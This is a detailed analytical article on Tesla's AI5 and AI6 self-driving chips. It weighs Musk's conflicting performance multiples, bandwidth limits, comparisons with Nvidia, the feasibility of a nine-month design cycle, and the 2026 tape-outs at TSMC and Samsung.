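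AI5's power use is no better documented. Musk told shareholders in November that AI5 would use about a third of the power of Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 generation of data-centre chips, for roughly comparable performance. Nvidia rates the B200, a Blackwell chip, at up to 1,000 watts, so a third would be about 330 watts. But in January 2026 he wrote that AI5 was "Roughly Hopper class as single SoC and Blackwell as dual", in a post that thegeek.games reproduces. Hopper is the generation before Blackwell, and an SoC, or system on a chip, here means one AI5. If two AI5 chips match Blackwell and together use a third of its power, each would draw about 170 watts. The whole AI4 computer, which has two chips, has a label rating of 160 watts.

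The table compares Musk's descriptions of the chip at the two events with what he left out.

| Feature | What Musk said in October or November 2025 | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted parts | graphics processor, image signal processor | the rest of the "long list" |
| Size | half a reticle | exact area, number of transistors |
| Number format | mostly integer, floating point possible | number of bits |
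| Softmax in hardware | nothing | number of steps, share of running time |
| Memory | nothing | type, capacity, bandwidth |
| Power | about a third of Blackwell's | watts per chip |
| Peak speed | multiples of AI4 only | TOPS, and at what precision |

### Five, ten, twelve, forty and fifty times AI4

At least six different multiples have been used to compare AI5 with AI4. They conflict less than they appear to, because "AI4" can mean either one chip or the board with two, and some of the multiples don't measure raw speed.

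| Multiple | Compared with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | two AI4 chips | computing speed |
| 8 | probably one AI4 chip | raw computing speed |
| 10 | one AI4 chip, where the basis is clear | raw computing speed |
| 12 | not stated | computing speed |
| 40 | not stated | "some metrics", apparently softmax |
| 50 | not stated | best case, with software written for the chip |

At Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting, Musk said that AI5 has five times the computing power of two AI4 chips, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026). The IT之家 article puts AI4 at about 500 TOPS. If that is the speed of the two-chip board, the sum is simple:

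- AI4 board: 500 TOPS, or 250 per chip
- AI5: 5 × 500 = 2,500 TOPS
- AI5 compared with one AI4 chip: 2,500 / 250 = 10

So "five times" and "ten times" are the same claim. The result is at the top of the 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS range that TeslaMagz gave after the October 2025 call and described as roughly five times AI4. It also agrees with Wccftech's expectation of "close to 2500 TOPS".

The agreement isn't strong evidence, though, because somebody may have produced the range of 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS by multiplying AI4's supposed speed, 250 TOPS per chip, by Musk's own figures of eight and ten. That supposed speed is also doubtful. Patel and Kostovic's count of AI4's arithmetic units gives about 244 TOPS for the two-chip board, roughly half the supposed 500. The higher figure may be for arithmetic on less precise numbers. If 244 is right and AI5 is ten times as fast as one AI4 chip, AI5 would reach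 only about 1,220 TOPS.

Musk has also cited a tenfold improvement more consistently than any other multiple. He told shareholders in June 2024 that the chip would be ten times as capable as AI4, without giving a basis, and on the October 2025 call he lowered his figure from 40 times to "safely" ten. A year later, Tesla put AI5 about an order of magnitude above AI4 on its third-quarter call, according to 胡 (2026), *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Faisal adds that this figure was for a single AI5 chip. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026) reports that Musk applied it to raw computing power.

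The eightfold figure, from Dataconomy, also refers to raw computing power and is close enough to ten that Tesla may simply have raised the clock speed or its estimate in the meantime. The twelvefold figure deserves the least weight of all the multiples for computing speed. IT之家 and Faisal both attribute it to Musk, but neither gives the basis. Twelve times one AI4 chip would be 3,000 TOPS, which is above every published estimate for AI5, and twelve times the AI4 board would be 6,000.

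On the October call, Musk said AI5 would be 40 times better "by some metrics". Dataconomy links this figure to softmax, but going from 40 steps to "a few" would reduce the step count by a factor of perhaps ten or fifteen. A 40-fold gain would also require faster steps or more of them in parallel. Neither Musk nor the article gives the calculation.

Even a true 40-fold gain on one operation would speed up a whole network by much less than 40-fold. Suppose AI4 spends 20% of its time on softmax, and AI5 runs softmax 40 times as fast and everything else eight times as fast. AI5 then needs 0.20/40 + 0.80/8 = 0.105 of the original time, so the network runs about 9.5 times as fast. If softmax had taken up half of AI4's time, the gain would be about 13. It would approach 40 only if softmax had taken up nearly all of AI4's time.

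The Driven's *Elon Musk says Tesla AI 5 chip design “almost done”* quotes the claim from the November 2025 shareholder meeting that "AI5 has potential to be 50x more performant than AI4". Musk didn't use the number when he presented the chip there, so the line may come from a slide. EconoTimes later described the gain as "up to" 50 times if Tesla engineers the chip and its software together, and said it varies by task. Part of such a gain would come from the software. A network trained for AI5's number formats could run much better on AI5 than on AI4, but that comparison would overstate the chip's advantage, because Tesla could also keep improving the software for AI4.

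### Why ten times the arithmetic can mean five times the speed

A chip can read weights from memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a pass through the network takes. If AI5 has ten times AI4's arithmetic speed but only five times its bandwidth, the speedup depends on how many times the chip can use each weight after reading it.

One AI4 chip needed about 18 milliseconds to read the 4 gigabytes of network weights in the earlier example. AI5 needs 3.6 milliseconds if its bandwidth is 1,120 gigabytes per second. The table assumes arithmetic speeds of 250 TOPS for AI4 and 2,500 TOPS for AI5.

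| Operations per byte of weights | AI4 arithmetic | AI4 total | AI5 arithmetic | AI5 total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 ms | 17.9 ms | 0.003 ms | 3.6 ms | 5.0 times |
| 1,500 | 24 ms | 24 ms | 2.4 ms | 3.6 ms | 6.7 times |
| 10,000 | 160 ms | 160 ms | 16 ms | 16 ms | 10 times |

The top row resembles a transformer that produces its output one piece at a time. With 8-bit weights, each byte is used for only one multiplication and one addition before the chip has to fetch the next. The chip therefore spends almost all its time reading weights, the extra arithmetic units sit idle, and the speedup equals the increase in bandwidth. The bottom row resembles a convolutional network, which speeds up by the full factor of ten.

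Tesla's driving software is somewhere between these extremes. The cameras supply a lot of data at once, so the chip can reuse many of the weights. But Musk said on the October 2025 call that Tesla would increase the number of parameters in its driving networks tenfold, and he wanted to add reasoning. If that reasoning happens one piece at a time, as in a chatbot, it belongs near the top of the table. In 2023, SemiAnalysis described language models as "heavily memory bandwidth bottlenecked" when explaining why Tesla's Dojo computer suited images and not text.

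Bandwidth also limits how a large memory can be used. Reading 144 gigabytes at 1,120 gigabytes per second takes 129 milliseconds, so a network that filled the memory and used all its weights on each pass could run fewer than eight times a second, which is slow for steering a car. A large memory is more useful for holding several networks, or one that uses only some of its weights on each pass.

### Comparisons with Nvidia

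Musk has compared AI5 with Nvidia's chips about as often as with AI4, and his claims about its efficiency have changed little. On the October 2025 call, he said he expected AI5 to be more efficient than every other chip, with perhaps two or three times the performance per watt and ten times the performance per dollar. At the November shareholder meeting, he claimed it would use a third of Blackwell's power and cost much less than 10% as much. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that in January 2026 he described the chip as Hopper class, then said it would cost far less and use far less power. Wccftech's *Tesla Goes All In on Chipmaking* quotes him as calling the price "peanuts".

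By June, Musk's wording had become looser. *Elon Musk Says He's Building a Chip "2 to 3 Times" Better* (Moadel, 2026) quotes him telling the investor Ron Baron that the chip would be "two to three times better than NVIDIA" at 10% of the cost. That is a far bigger claim than his October one unless "better" means performance per watt. It probably does, because *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reported the same numbers in August as performance per watt in cars and robots.

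Equating one AI5 with Nvidia's Hopper and two with Blackwell is reasonable for peak arithmetic. The best-known Hopper chip, the H100, can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second (TOPS) by Nvidia's published specifications, not counting gains from skipping zeros. The B200, a Blackwell chip, can do about 4,500. If Tesla's figure of 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS also refers to 8-bit numbers, one AI5 would match the H100 and two would match the B200.

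The comparison fails for memory bandwidth. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and the B200 about 8,000, against perhaps 1,120 for one AI5 and 2,240 for two. On the transformer in the top row of the table, an H100 would finish a pass in 1.2 milliseconds and AI5 in 3.6. AI5 could even lose its advantage in performance per watt in such cases. If it draws only 170 watts, it moves 6.6 gigabytes per second per watt, compared with 8 for the B200. These numbers are rough because Tesla has not published AI5's bandwidth or power, but the gap is wide enough that "Blackwell as dual" can hold only for some kinds of work.

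The claim about cost depends on whether Musk means the price of a chip or the cost of making it. Tesla pays the foundries roughly what it costs to make AI5, plus their profit. A company that buys from Nvidia also pays Nvidia's profit, and Nvidia has recently kept about three-quarters of its revenue after the cost of making its products. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a rival that costs $10 to make is ten times cheaper than the selling price but only 2.5 times cheaper to make. The saving is still real for Tesla, which would otherwise pay the selling price, but some of it goes on designing the chip, an expense that Nvidia spreads over many customers.

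A smaller chip with ordinary memory should be cheaper to make. Tom's Hardware noted that AI5 sits on an organic base with standard memory packages around it. Nvidia's data-centre chips get their bandwidth from stacked memory and more elaborate packaging. Tesla has therefore saved money partly by giving up bandwidth that Nvidia's customers pay for.

Musk acknowledged at the November meeting that AI5 is "not meant to be a general purpose chip". Nvidia's chips have to train networks as well as run them, support scientific computing with very precise numbers, and keep running software that customers wrote years ago. AI5 can leave out whatever Tesla doesn't use. It may well beat an H100 on Tesla's driving networks but be useless for much of the work people buy an H100 to do. Musk told investors in October that Tesla was "not about to replace NVIDIA", and that it used both companies' hardware for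 training. He also said that Grok 5, a chatbot model from his company xAI, would only run effectively on Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB300, and that Tesla's own models were perhaps a twentieth to a tenth of Grok's size.

A fairer comparison is with Thor, Nvidia's chip for cars, which also has to run on limited power. AI5 is at least twice as fast as Thor if its 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS refers to 8-bit numbers, but the two are close if it refers to 4-bit numbers. Thor was also available earlier. Hopper will be five years old by the time AI5 reaches volume production in 2027, and Musk said on the October call that Nvidia keeps improving.

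The figures in these comparisons come from Musk and Tesla, or from journalists and enthusiasts working from their statements, rather than from independent measurements. When the first sample appeared, Tom's Hardware wrote that Tesla had not disclosed the chip's exact performance. A useful test would run the same network on AI5 and an Nvidia chip, with the same accuracy and response time, and measure the power used by the whole board, including the memory. Tesla makes AI5 for its own products, so outsiders may not be able to run this test until they can remove a chip from a robot.

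## Whether a nine-month design cycle is possible

Musk set two targets for the pace of Tesla's chip development within eight weeks. In November 2025, he set a goal of bringing one new chip to volume production every 12 months, and in his January 2026 post he gave a target of nine months for the design cycle. The two targets measure different things, since design ends before volume production begins. Musk didn't explain in the January post how they fit together.

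He also did not specify which chips the target covers. Tesla North quotes him as mentioning AI5 and AI6, then promising AI7, AI8 and AI9 and ending the same sentence with "aiming for a 9 month design cycle". Liang and Kuo, in *Musk plans to cut AI chip design cycle to 9 months*, applied the target to AI7, AI8 and AI9. Electrek applied it to every chip from AI6 onwards. Ynetnews' *Musk challenges Nvidia and AMD, vows new AI chip every nine months* presented it as a promise about how often new chips would appear. His wording allows all these readings, but only AI6 has a schedule detailed enough to check.

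### What the nine months could measure

Nine months may mean the time from the start of a design to its tape-out. AI3 took 18 months by Hamilton's dates. AI5 took at least 24 if it was a single project, because Tesla was already calling it "pretty much designed" two years before it taped out. On this reading, Tesla would have to design a more complicated chip than AI3 in half the time.

Musk may instead have meant the interval between one tape-out and the next. Each chip could then take two years or more to design, as long as Tesla started a new one every nine months. AI3 taped out in August 2017 and AI5 in April 2026, with AI4 in between, so the two intervals averaged 52 months.

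Musk may instead have meant the interval between products reaching volume production, as in November. That interval depends on the foundries as much as on Tesla's engineers. Outlook Business' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Confirms AI5 Chip Design Nears Completion* lists tape-out, wafer yields, packaging supply and how fast factories ramp up as the factors that would decide whether Tesla could keep even a yearly pace.

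| Nine months between | Tesla's record | Deadline for AI6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of design and tape-out | 18 months for AI3, at least 24 for AI5 | late August 2026 |
| One tape-out and the next | 52 months on average | mid-January 2027 |
| One chip in volume and the next | about four years | first quarter of 2028 |

The nine-month figure fits Musk's other statements best if it means the interval between tape-outs. In March 2026, a month before AI5 taped out, he said AI6 might tape out in December, about eight months after AI5. He can't have been counting from the start of work on AI6, because Tesla North's *Elon Musk* (2025) quotes him as saying in November 2025 that Tesla was "starting work on AI6", 13 months before the possible tape-out date.

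### Working on several chips at once

A company can tape out a new chip every nine months even if each one takes longer to design, as long as it works on several at once. If a design takes L months and a new one is due every C months, about L/C designs are in progress at a time. A 27-month design and a nine-month interval would mean 27/9 = 3 designs in progress. The 27-month figure is only an illustration, but it is close to the minimum design time for AI5.

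| Chip | Team | Design starts | Tape-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | month 0 | month 27 |
| B | 2 | month 9 | month 36 |
| C | 3 | month 18 | month 45 |
| D | 1 | month 27 | month 54 |

From month 18, three chips are always in progress, and from month 27, one tapes out every nine months, though no engineer works any faster. If each design took 18 months, as AI3's did, two teams would be enough.

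The teams don't have to be complete. Architects do most of their work early and layout engineers do most of theirs late, so a company can pass each chip from one group of specialists to the next. Each group then has nine months per chip. But a late chip holds up the ones behind it, because the layout engineers can't start on B until they finish A.

Something like that probably happened with AI5. Even with all its chip engineers free to work on one chip, Tesla needed six months of weekend work to reach tape-out. If each chip needs all of those engineers, few are left to work on the next, so Tesla would have to change how it staffs its projects before it could tape out a chip every nine months. Musk's repeated appeals for engineers suggest that he knows this.

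Overlap also limits what engineers can learn from one chip before they finish the next. With AI3's timings, the first samples of chip A would come back in month 31, five months before B tapes out, so the team could still fix a shared fault in B. If A needed a respin, its revised design would go to the foundry in month 35, leaving the layout engineers with two deadlines a month apart. Chip A would reach customers' cars in month 46, after B and C had taped out. Herbert Ong argued in January that shorter cycles would let Tesla's engineers learn faster. That is true of faults that show up in the laboratory, but faults that appear only on the road would be found too late to fix in B or C.

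### The cost in engineers, masks and testing

Designing a chip takes the same amount of work however often a company does it, so a faster pace needs more engineers. If a design takes 9,000 engineer-months, one chip every 27 months would need about 333 engineers, one every 12 months would need 750, and one every nine months would need 1,000. Going from Musk's November target of 12 months to nine months would therefore take a third more engineers.

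Tesla can afford the masks for a nine-month design cycle. A full set for a 3- or 2-nanometre process costs tens of millions of dollars. At an assumed $30 million a set, with two foundries for each chip, four generations in three years would require $240 million of masks, compared with $60 million for one generation. Respins would add to that. Tesla told investors it would spend more than $20 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla AI6 chip delayed ~6 months as Samsung 2nm production slips*.

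Testing is harder to scale. Electrek estimates that chips of this kind take 12 to 18 months to go from tape-out to volume production. If Tesla finished a design every nine months, it would always have one or two finished designs in testing while three more were still in development. Each design needs its own boards, test programs and engineers who know it well.

A shorter interval also spreads each generation's design cost over fewer chips. Suppose one generation costs $600 million to design and prepare for manufacture, and Tesla uses two million chips a year. That comes to $100 a chip over three years, but $400 over nine months. The increase would make it harder to achieve the low cost that Musk has promised for AI5 and its successors.

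Enough volume would make the expense bearable, and Musk predicted that Tesla's would be "the highest volume AI chips in the world." A commenter on 3DTested's *Elon Musk reveals roadmap with nine-month cadence for new AI processor releases* doubted that Tesla had an advantage. From Nvidia's annual revenue and an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the commenter estimated that Nvidia sells about four million data-centre processors a year, roughly double the number of cars Tesla sells. The price is a guess, and a car with AI4 contains two chips, so the companies' chip volumes may be closer than that. But Tesla would need robots in large numbers to clearly exceed Nvidia's volume.

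### How often other companies release chips

Nvidia and AMD both release AI chips about once a year, but some of those releases are improved versions of existing designs. Nvidia's Hopper generation came out in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. In the years between, it sold improved versions, such as a Hopper chip with more and faster memory. AMD's new accelerator in 2024 was mostly the previous year's chip with more memory. These are the two companies people cite as the fastest in the business, and they take about two years between major redesigns.

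Apple has released a new iPhone processor every year for more than a decade. Apple is the best example of a steady release schedule, and Electrek cited it in January for that reason, adding that each chip takes years to develop. Apple releases one a year by overlapping their development.

Google released seven generations of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip for its own data centres, between 2015 and 2025. It averaged one every 20 months, and recently about one a year. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that they had designed, verified, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months, which places it among the fastest well-documented chip projects. If manufacturing took four months, as it did for AI3's first samples, the design took 11 months at most.

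| Company | Time between chips | Time to design one |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1 year, about 2 between major redesigns | years, with overlapping projects |
| AMD | about 1 year | years, with overlapping projects |
| Apple | 1 year | years, according to Electrek |
| Google | 20 months on average, about 1 year recently | 15 months for the first TPU, including installation |
| Tesla | about 4 years | 18 months for AI3, at least 24 for AI5 |

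The first TPU shows that a small team can design a useful AI chip in under a year, but it was a much simpler project than AI6. Google used a mature 28-nanometre process, left out general-purpose processor cores, and put the chip on a card that plugged into an ordinary server. The chip also didn't have to withstand summer heat inside a car.

An interval of nine months between tape-outs is therefore ambitious but not absurd. It is three months shorter than the yearly schedule that several companies with large teams and long practice already keep. The difficulty for Tesla is that it would have to go from a new chip every four years to one every nine months, about five times as often. EVMagz called the target "unusually fast for the semiconductor industry", which is a fair description if nine months is the interval between tape-outs, but a large understatement if it is the time from the start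 of a design to its tape-out.

### Verification, safety and software

3DTested expects verification, safety and software stability to be the bottleneck, rather than the design itself. Siemens EDA's survey supports the point about verification, and respins are now so common that a nine-month plan with no time for one would usually fail.

A commenter on the article replied that engineers can reuse most of one chip's tests for the next. This is true for blocks that don't change, but many faults come from how blocks interact, and a new chip has new interactions even when most of its blocks are old.

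Car electronics also have to meet ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. The manufacturer has to work out how a fault in the chip could cause an accident, design the chip to prevent or detect that fault, and document the evidence in a safety case. 3DTested argues that this makes a short cycle easier, because it pushes companies towards small changes and fixed interfaces. The standard does favour small changes, but every change still means going back over part of the safety case. Some of the qualification tests also run for a fixed time that extra staff can't shorten. One standard test for car chips keeps samples running hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

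Tesla could get around this by using the chip in robots first. Musk has said that AI6 will go into Optimus robots and training computers before cars, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026). Car safety rules would then not delay its first use, although robots that work near people need their own safety checks.

A nine-month cycle would make software support harder over time, because Tesla would have to keep supporting old chips as it added new ones. If it put every new chip into cars that stay on the road for 12 years, it would eventually have 16 generations to support at once. Tesla already struggles to support two. Teslarati reported, on the same page as its article *Elon Musk teases expectations for Tesla’s AI6 self-driving chip*, that owners of AI3 cars had been stuck on roughly the same version of FSD since early 2025 when Tesla prepared a reduced version, V14 Lite,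 for them in 2026.

Tesla could avoid most of this by keeping the chips compatible, so that one version of the software runs on several generations. It has a similar goal for AI5: Tesla North reports that Musk wants the AI software to work "identically" on the TSMC and Samsung versions. Tesla could also skip generations in its cars.

The same commenter asked how it could make sense to release chips faster than TSMC and Samsung introduce new process nodes. A major node arrives every two or three years, so a company releasing a chip every nine months would design about three for each node. Only one of them would benefit from smaller transistors, and the others would have to improve through better design. That can work for a while. Nvidia's improved versions stay on the same node or close to it, and much of their gain comes from memory. But Musk has suggested a larger gain for AI6, which he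 thinks could match two AI5 chips "in the same half reticle and same process node", according to Teslarati.

### Small changes and reused parts

The best argument for the nine-month cycle is that Tesla need not design each chip from scratch. 3DTested considers the target realistic only if AI6 to AI9 are small steps on a common platform. The chips would share the core architecture, programming model, memory arrangement, safety framework and most of the circuit blocks, and Tesla would only add computing units, adjust the on-chip memory or move to a new manufacturing node. A new memory type or safety architecture would lengthen the schedule.

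Tesla can do this more easily because it is its own customer and can change the software and the chip together. Another comment under the article pointed out that Nvidia also reuses a great deal, so reuse can make a fast pace possible, but it doesn't explain why Tesla should be faster than Nvidia.

AI6 meets some of 3DTested's conditions. It is planned to have the same size and node as AI5. According to 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), it would also have the same kind of package, which combines several pieces of silicon in one module. Tesla has assigned AI6 to Samsung alone, which would avoid the second layout that AI5 needed.

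AI6 does not meet the memory condition for a nine-month design cycle. *Если кто-то сможет создать чип лучше, я с удовольствием пожму ему руку* (Jin, 2026) reports that AI6 will replace LPDDR5X with LPDDR6, a newer standard with a different interface, so Tesla can't simply copy that part of AI5. According to IT之家, about half of AI6's accelerators will work with fast on-chip memory (SRAM) to avoid delays from main memory. This is a sensible way to address AI5's bandwidth limits, but it changes how data moves through the chip, so the software and tests must change too.

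AI7, the first chip Musk named alongside the nine-month figure, is an even worse fit for it. According to Tesla North, he said in November 2025 that AI7 "will need different fabs, as it is more adventurous". Changing factories means a new layout and new design rules, and usually new versions of the circuit blocks bought from other companies. AI6.5 could more plausibly follow its predecessor by nine months. IT之家 describes it as an intermediate version of AI6 that Musk revealed in the spring of 2026, which sounds much like the improved versions that Nvidia sells between its redesigns.

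### AI tools for chip design

Musk is also counting on AI to speed up the work. Invezz reports that in a November 2025 recruiting post he asked in particular for people who could apply advanced AI to chip design, and in March 2026 he said AI6's date depended on "acceleration using AI".

There is evidence that such tools work on parts of chip design. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes and improves programs, had found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. Google's engineers checked the change and adopted it. In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's models had made parts of its first chip considerably smaller. He said OpenAI's engineers would have found the same improvements, but perhaps a month later.

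Those examples show better circuits and some saved weeks, but none shows a project that took half as long. AI models have become much better at programming since then. Hardware description code is similar enough to ordinary code that chip teams should benefit, especially in writing tests and tracing failures, which take up much of verification. Siemens EDA's 2026 survey results don't show this benefit yet, but many of the surveyed projects began before the best tools existed, so the survey is a poor guide to a chip started now.

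If AI3's 18 months consisted of 13 months of specification, coding and verification and 5 months of layout, and AI tools sped up only the first part, Tesla would have to do those 13 months of work in 4 to reach nine months in total. That is more than three times as fast. If the tools also cut layout to 3 months, Tesla would have 6 months for the rest and would need to work only a little over twice as fast. That smaller speedup seems possible within a few years. Even with a nine-month design cycle, manufacturing the first samples would still take about four months, and heat tests would still take six weeks.

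Tesla needs much less from AI to reach the nearer goal of a tape-out every nine months. If AI tools cut a 27-month design to 18 months, Tesla could keep that pace with two overlapping projects instead of three.

### AI6 from January to December 2026

In early November 2025, before AI6 had a nine-month target, Musk said the chip would use the same factories as AI5, perform about twice as well and aim for volume production in mid-2028. An earlier Korean report had put its production in 2027 or 2028, according to TrendForce. Mid-2028 would be about a year after AI5, in line with the 12-month goal. In the January 2026 post, Musk said only that AI6 was in early stages.

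On 18 March 2026, Han Jin-man, the head of Samsung's foundry business, told shareholders that volume production of Tesla's next chip would begin in Texas in the second half of 2027. SamMobile (2026) links this to AI6, but Han may have meant AI5. Samsung also makes a version of AI5 at the same Texas factory on its 2-nanometre process, as Electrek (2026) reported in July.

On 19 March, Musk posted that with "some luck" and AI, Tesla "might be able to" tape out AI6 in December. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s AI Hardware Push* presented this possibility as a target in its headline and summary.

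Electrek reported the same month that AI6 was about six months late, citing the Korean trade publication The Elec, which had learned that Samsung had postponed a prototype run planned for April on its 2-nanometre process. The run was a multi-project wafer, on which several customers put test designs and share the cost of the masks. Electrek concluded that volume production of AI6 would slip to late 2027 and that the chip would not reach cars or robots before 2028. Digital Today reported that people in the industry held the same view.

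That delay is less clear than the headline suggests. Samsung's plans may well have slipped, as The Elec reported, but late 2027 is still earlier than the mid-2028 date Musk had given for AI6 in November. The postponed run could still have made a December tape-out riskier. If it took place in October and the samples needed four months, they would come back in February 2027, too late to help. But Tesla was also designing AI5 for the same process, which gave it another way to learn about the process.

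In April, Electrek put AI6's volume production in the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest. In June, Musk wrote that AI6's engineering reviews were going well and that the chip might set a record for usable computing power per wafer. IT之家 described AI6 as still in engineering design and expected production in the second half of 2028, a date it calculated by adding nine months to its date for AI5. In July, according to Jin, Musk said AI6 would be the most powerful chip in the world for use inside devices rather than data centres.

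The specification was still changing in October, when HardverFokusz.hu reported that Musk had reduced the planned memory of both AI5 and AI6, with AI6 cut by a third to 144 gigabytes. This need not have delayed either chip, because the memory sits in separate packages beside the processor. Tesla can fit lower-capacity packages without changing the processor's design, as long as the interface stays the same.

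In November, Tesla showed a new roadmap that renames the chips SI4, SI5 and SI6, for "super intelligence". 快科技 and ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), both summarising Tom's Hardware, put AI6's arrival much later, in 2029 or 2030. Neither attributes the date to Tesla, and it comes up in a comparison with Nvidia's Rubin, so it may be Tom's Hardware's own estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* reports that Tesla expects AI6 to have 80 times AI4's computing performance. The roadmap gives AI5 40 times, so AI6 would still be twice as fast as AI5.

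| When | Who | Milestone | Date for AI6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Musk | volume production | mid-2028 |
| 18 March 2026 | Samsung | volume production, possibly of AI5 | second half of 2027 |
| 19 March 2026 | Musk | tape-out | perhaps December 2026 |
| March and April 2026 | Electrek | volume production | late 2027 at the earliest |
| June 2026 | IT之家 | production | second half of 2028 |
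| November 2026 | summaries of Tom's Hardware | arrival | 2029 or 2030 |

If the 2029 date is right, AI6 would enter production at least a year and a half after AI5, too late to meet the 12-month goal or any nine-month interval between products. That would be surprisingly late for a chip taped out in December 2026. Electrek's estimate of 12 to 18 months from tape-out to volume production would put AI6 in volume production between December 2027 and June 2028, which agrees with what Musk said in November 2025. Either the 2029 date is too pessimistic or Tesla no longer expects to tape out AI6 this winter.

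Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026 left open whether a nine-month design cycle is possible. According to the summary in 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), Musk gave a date for AI5 but no timetable for AI6 or AI7, which he mentioned only as possible future upgrades for Cybertruck owners.

AI6 did not tape out within nine months of the start of its design. That period ended in August 2026 if counted from Musk's remark about starting work, or in October if counted from the January post. Nine months from AI5's tape-out ends on 15 January 2027, and Tesla does not appear to have announced a tape-out of AI6 as of 5 December. AI6 could still meet that date, since six weeks remain and Musk has not publicly withdrawn his December estimate. But a tape-out later in 2027 is more likely, because AI5 needed almost five months after Musk called it "close to taping out", and he has not said even that much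 about AI6.

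## Two tape-outs and the wait for volume production, April to December 2026

Musk announced AI5's tape-out on X on 15 April 2026, 88 days after he had called the design almost done. He wrote, "Congrats to the @Tesla_AI chip design team on taping out AI5!" and attached a photograph of the chip (Electrek, 2026). In a reply, he thanked TSMC and Samsung. TechNode reports that he expected AI5 to become "one of the highest-volume AI chips in history", a slightly more modest prediction than the one he made in January.

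A week later, Tesla confirmed the tape-out to its shareholders in its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), which dates the completion of "the final chip design" to April. This is the firmest evidence for the tape-out, since a company takes more care over an investor document than over a social media post.

The photograph shows a finished package with a large chip in the middle and memory around it. In *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out*, Mujtaba read the date on the package as the 13th week of 2026 (23 to 29 March) and took that for the tape-out date. But a tape-out is the transfer of the design files to the factory, and a date code normally gives the week a factory assembled the package. AI3's first samples came back four months after tape-out. At that pace, a working AI5 assembled in late March would have come from files sent in late November 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Musk still calling the design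 unfinished in January.

Tesla may have packaged a dummy chip to test the assembly, which is common practice, or a chip from an earlier trial version. The dummy is the simpler explanation because it fits everything else Musk said. He did not claim in the post that the pictured chip worked.

### Which foundry, and which node

Musk thanked both TSMC and Samsung, so it was unclear which foundry had received the design in April. Electrek named TSMC and linked Samsung's 2-nanometre line to AI6. Shaik (2026), in *Elon Musk thanks Samsung for making first Tesla AI5 chip*, thought Samsung had received the design.

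The reports of 13 July 2026 mostly settled this. Sawyer Merritt, who posts Tesla news on X, had pointed to a post by a principal engineer at Samsung's foundry business. According to Design & Reuse's *Tesla-Samsung AI5 Chip Hits Tape-Out at Taylor Fab on 2nm Process*, the engineer confirmed the tape-out and wrote that AI5 "will soon be integrated into Tesla's newest products". Design & Reuse treats the post as Samsung's confirmation of the April tape-out, whereas Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, describes a second tape-out, several months after TSMC's.

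Shilov's reading is better because two foundries need two sets of files, and a Taiwanese report from November put TSMC's tape-out a quarter ahead of Samsung's, which matches April and July. The second tape-out is much less well documented than the first. The only source for it is one employee's post, and Samsung has not formally announced it. The files may also have reached the factory some weeks before the post.

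The nodes can be matched to the foundries in the same way. TSMC makes AI5 on a 3-nanometre process, which SemiWiki identified as N3 in July 2025. Samsung makes it on a 2-nanometre process at its new factory in Taylor, Texas. Musk's remark that AI6 might match two AI5 chips on the "same process node" supports the 2-nanometre figure for Samsung, because AI6 is a 2-nanometre Samsung chip. Electrek's April article correctly linked Samsung's 2-nanometre process to AI6, but Samsung uses that process for AI5 as well.

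By outside estimates, the transistor density of Samsung's 2-nanometre process is closer to that of TSMC's 3-nanometre process than to that of TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

### One design in two physical forms

Both versions of AI5 start from the same logic, but their physical designs differ because each foundry has its own library of ready-made logic gates, memory cells, and rules for how close together wires may run. In TSMC's 3-nanometre transistors, current flows through an upright fin with the gate on three sides, while in Samsung's 2-nanometre transistors it flows through thin stacked sheets that the gate surrounds completely.

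A layout that works at one foundry therefore can't be used at the other. Suppose the chip's clock ticks two billion times per second, giving a signal 500 picoseconds to get from one storage element to the next. If the signal passes through 20 gates at 20 picoseconds each and spends 60 picoseconds in the wire, it arrives in time, after 460 picoseconds. If each gate takes 22 picoseconds at the other foundry and the wire takes 80, it arrives after 520, too late. Engineers then have to shorten that path or slow the clock, and a large chip has millions of such paths.

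Some of the circuits Tesla buys from other companies need even more work. The blocks that drive signals to the memory packages depend on the electrical behaviour of individual transistors, so Tesla needs a different version of each block for each manufacturing process.

Musk wants Tesla's software to run identically on both chips. That requires the same instructions, the same number of accelerators and processor cores, the same amount of memory on and off the chip, and the same rounding. If the engineers use the same logic in both chips, they meet nearly all of these requirements without extra work, because identical logic produces identical bits on every clock cycle.

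Changing the logic to suit one process can cause problems, for instance if engineers add numbers in a different order to shorten a slow path. The order can change the result for floating-point numbers, though not for integers. If a chip keeps three significant digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The risk for Tesla is fairly low because it runs most of its networks on integers.

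Timing also has to match, because a car or robot that gets the right answer too late behaves differently. Tesla can set both versions to a speed that the slower one can sustain. The version made on the better process would then use less power and produce less heat.

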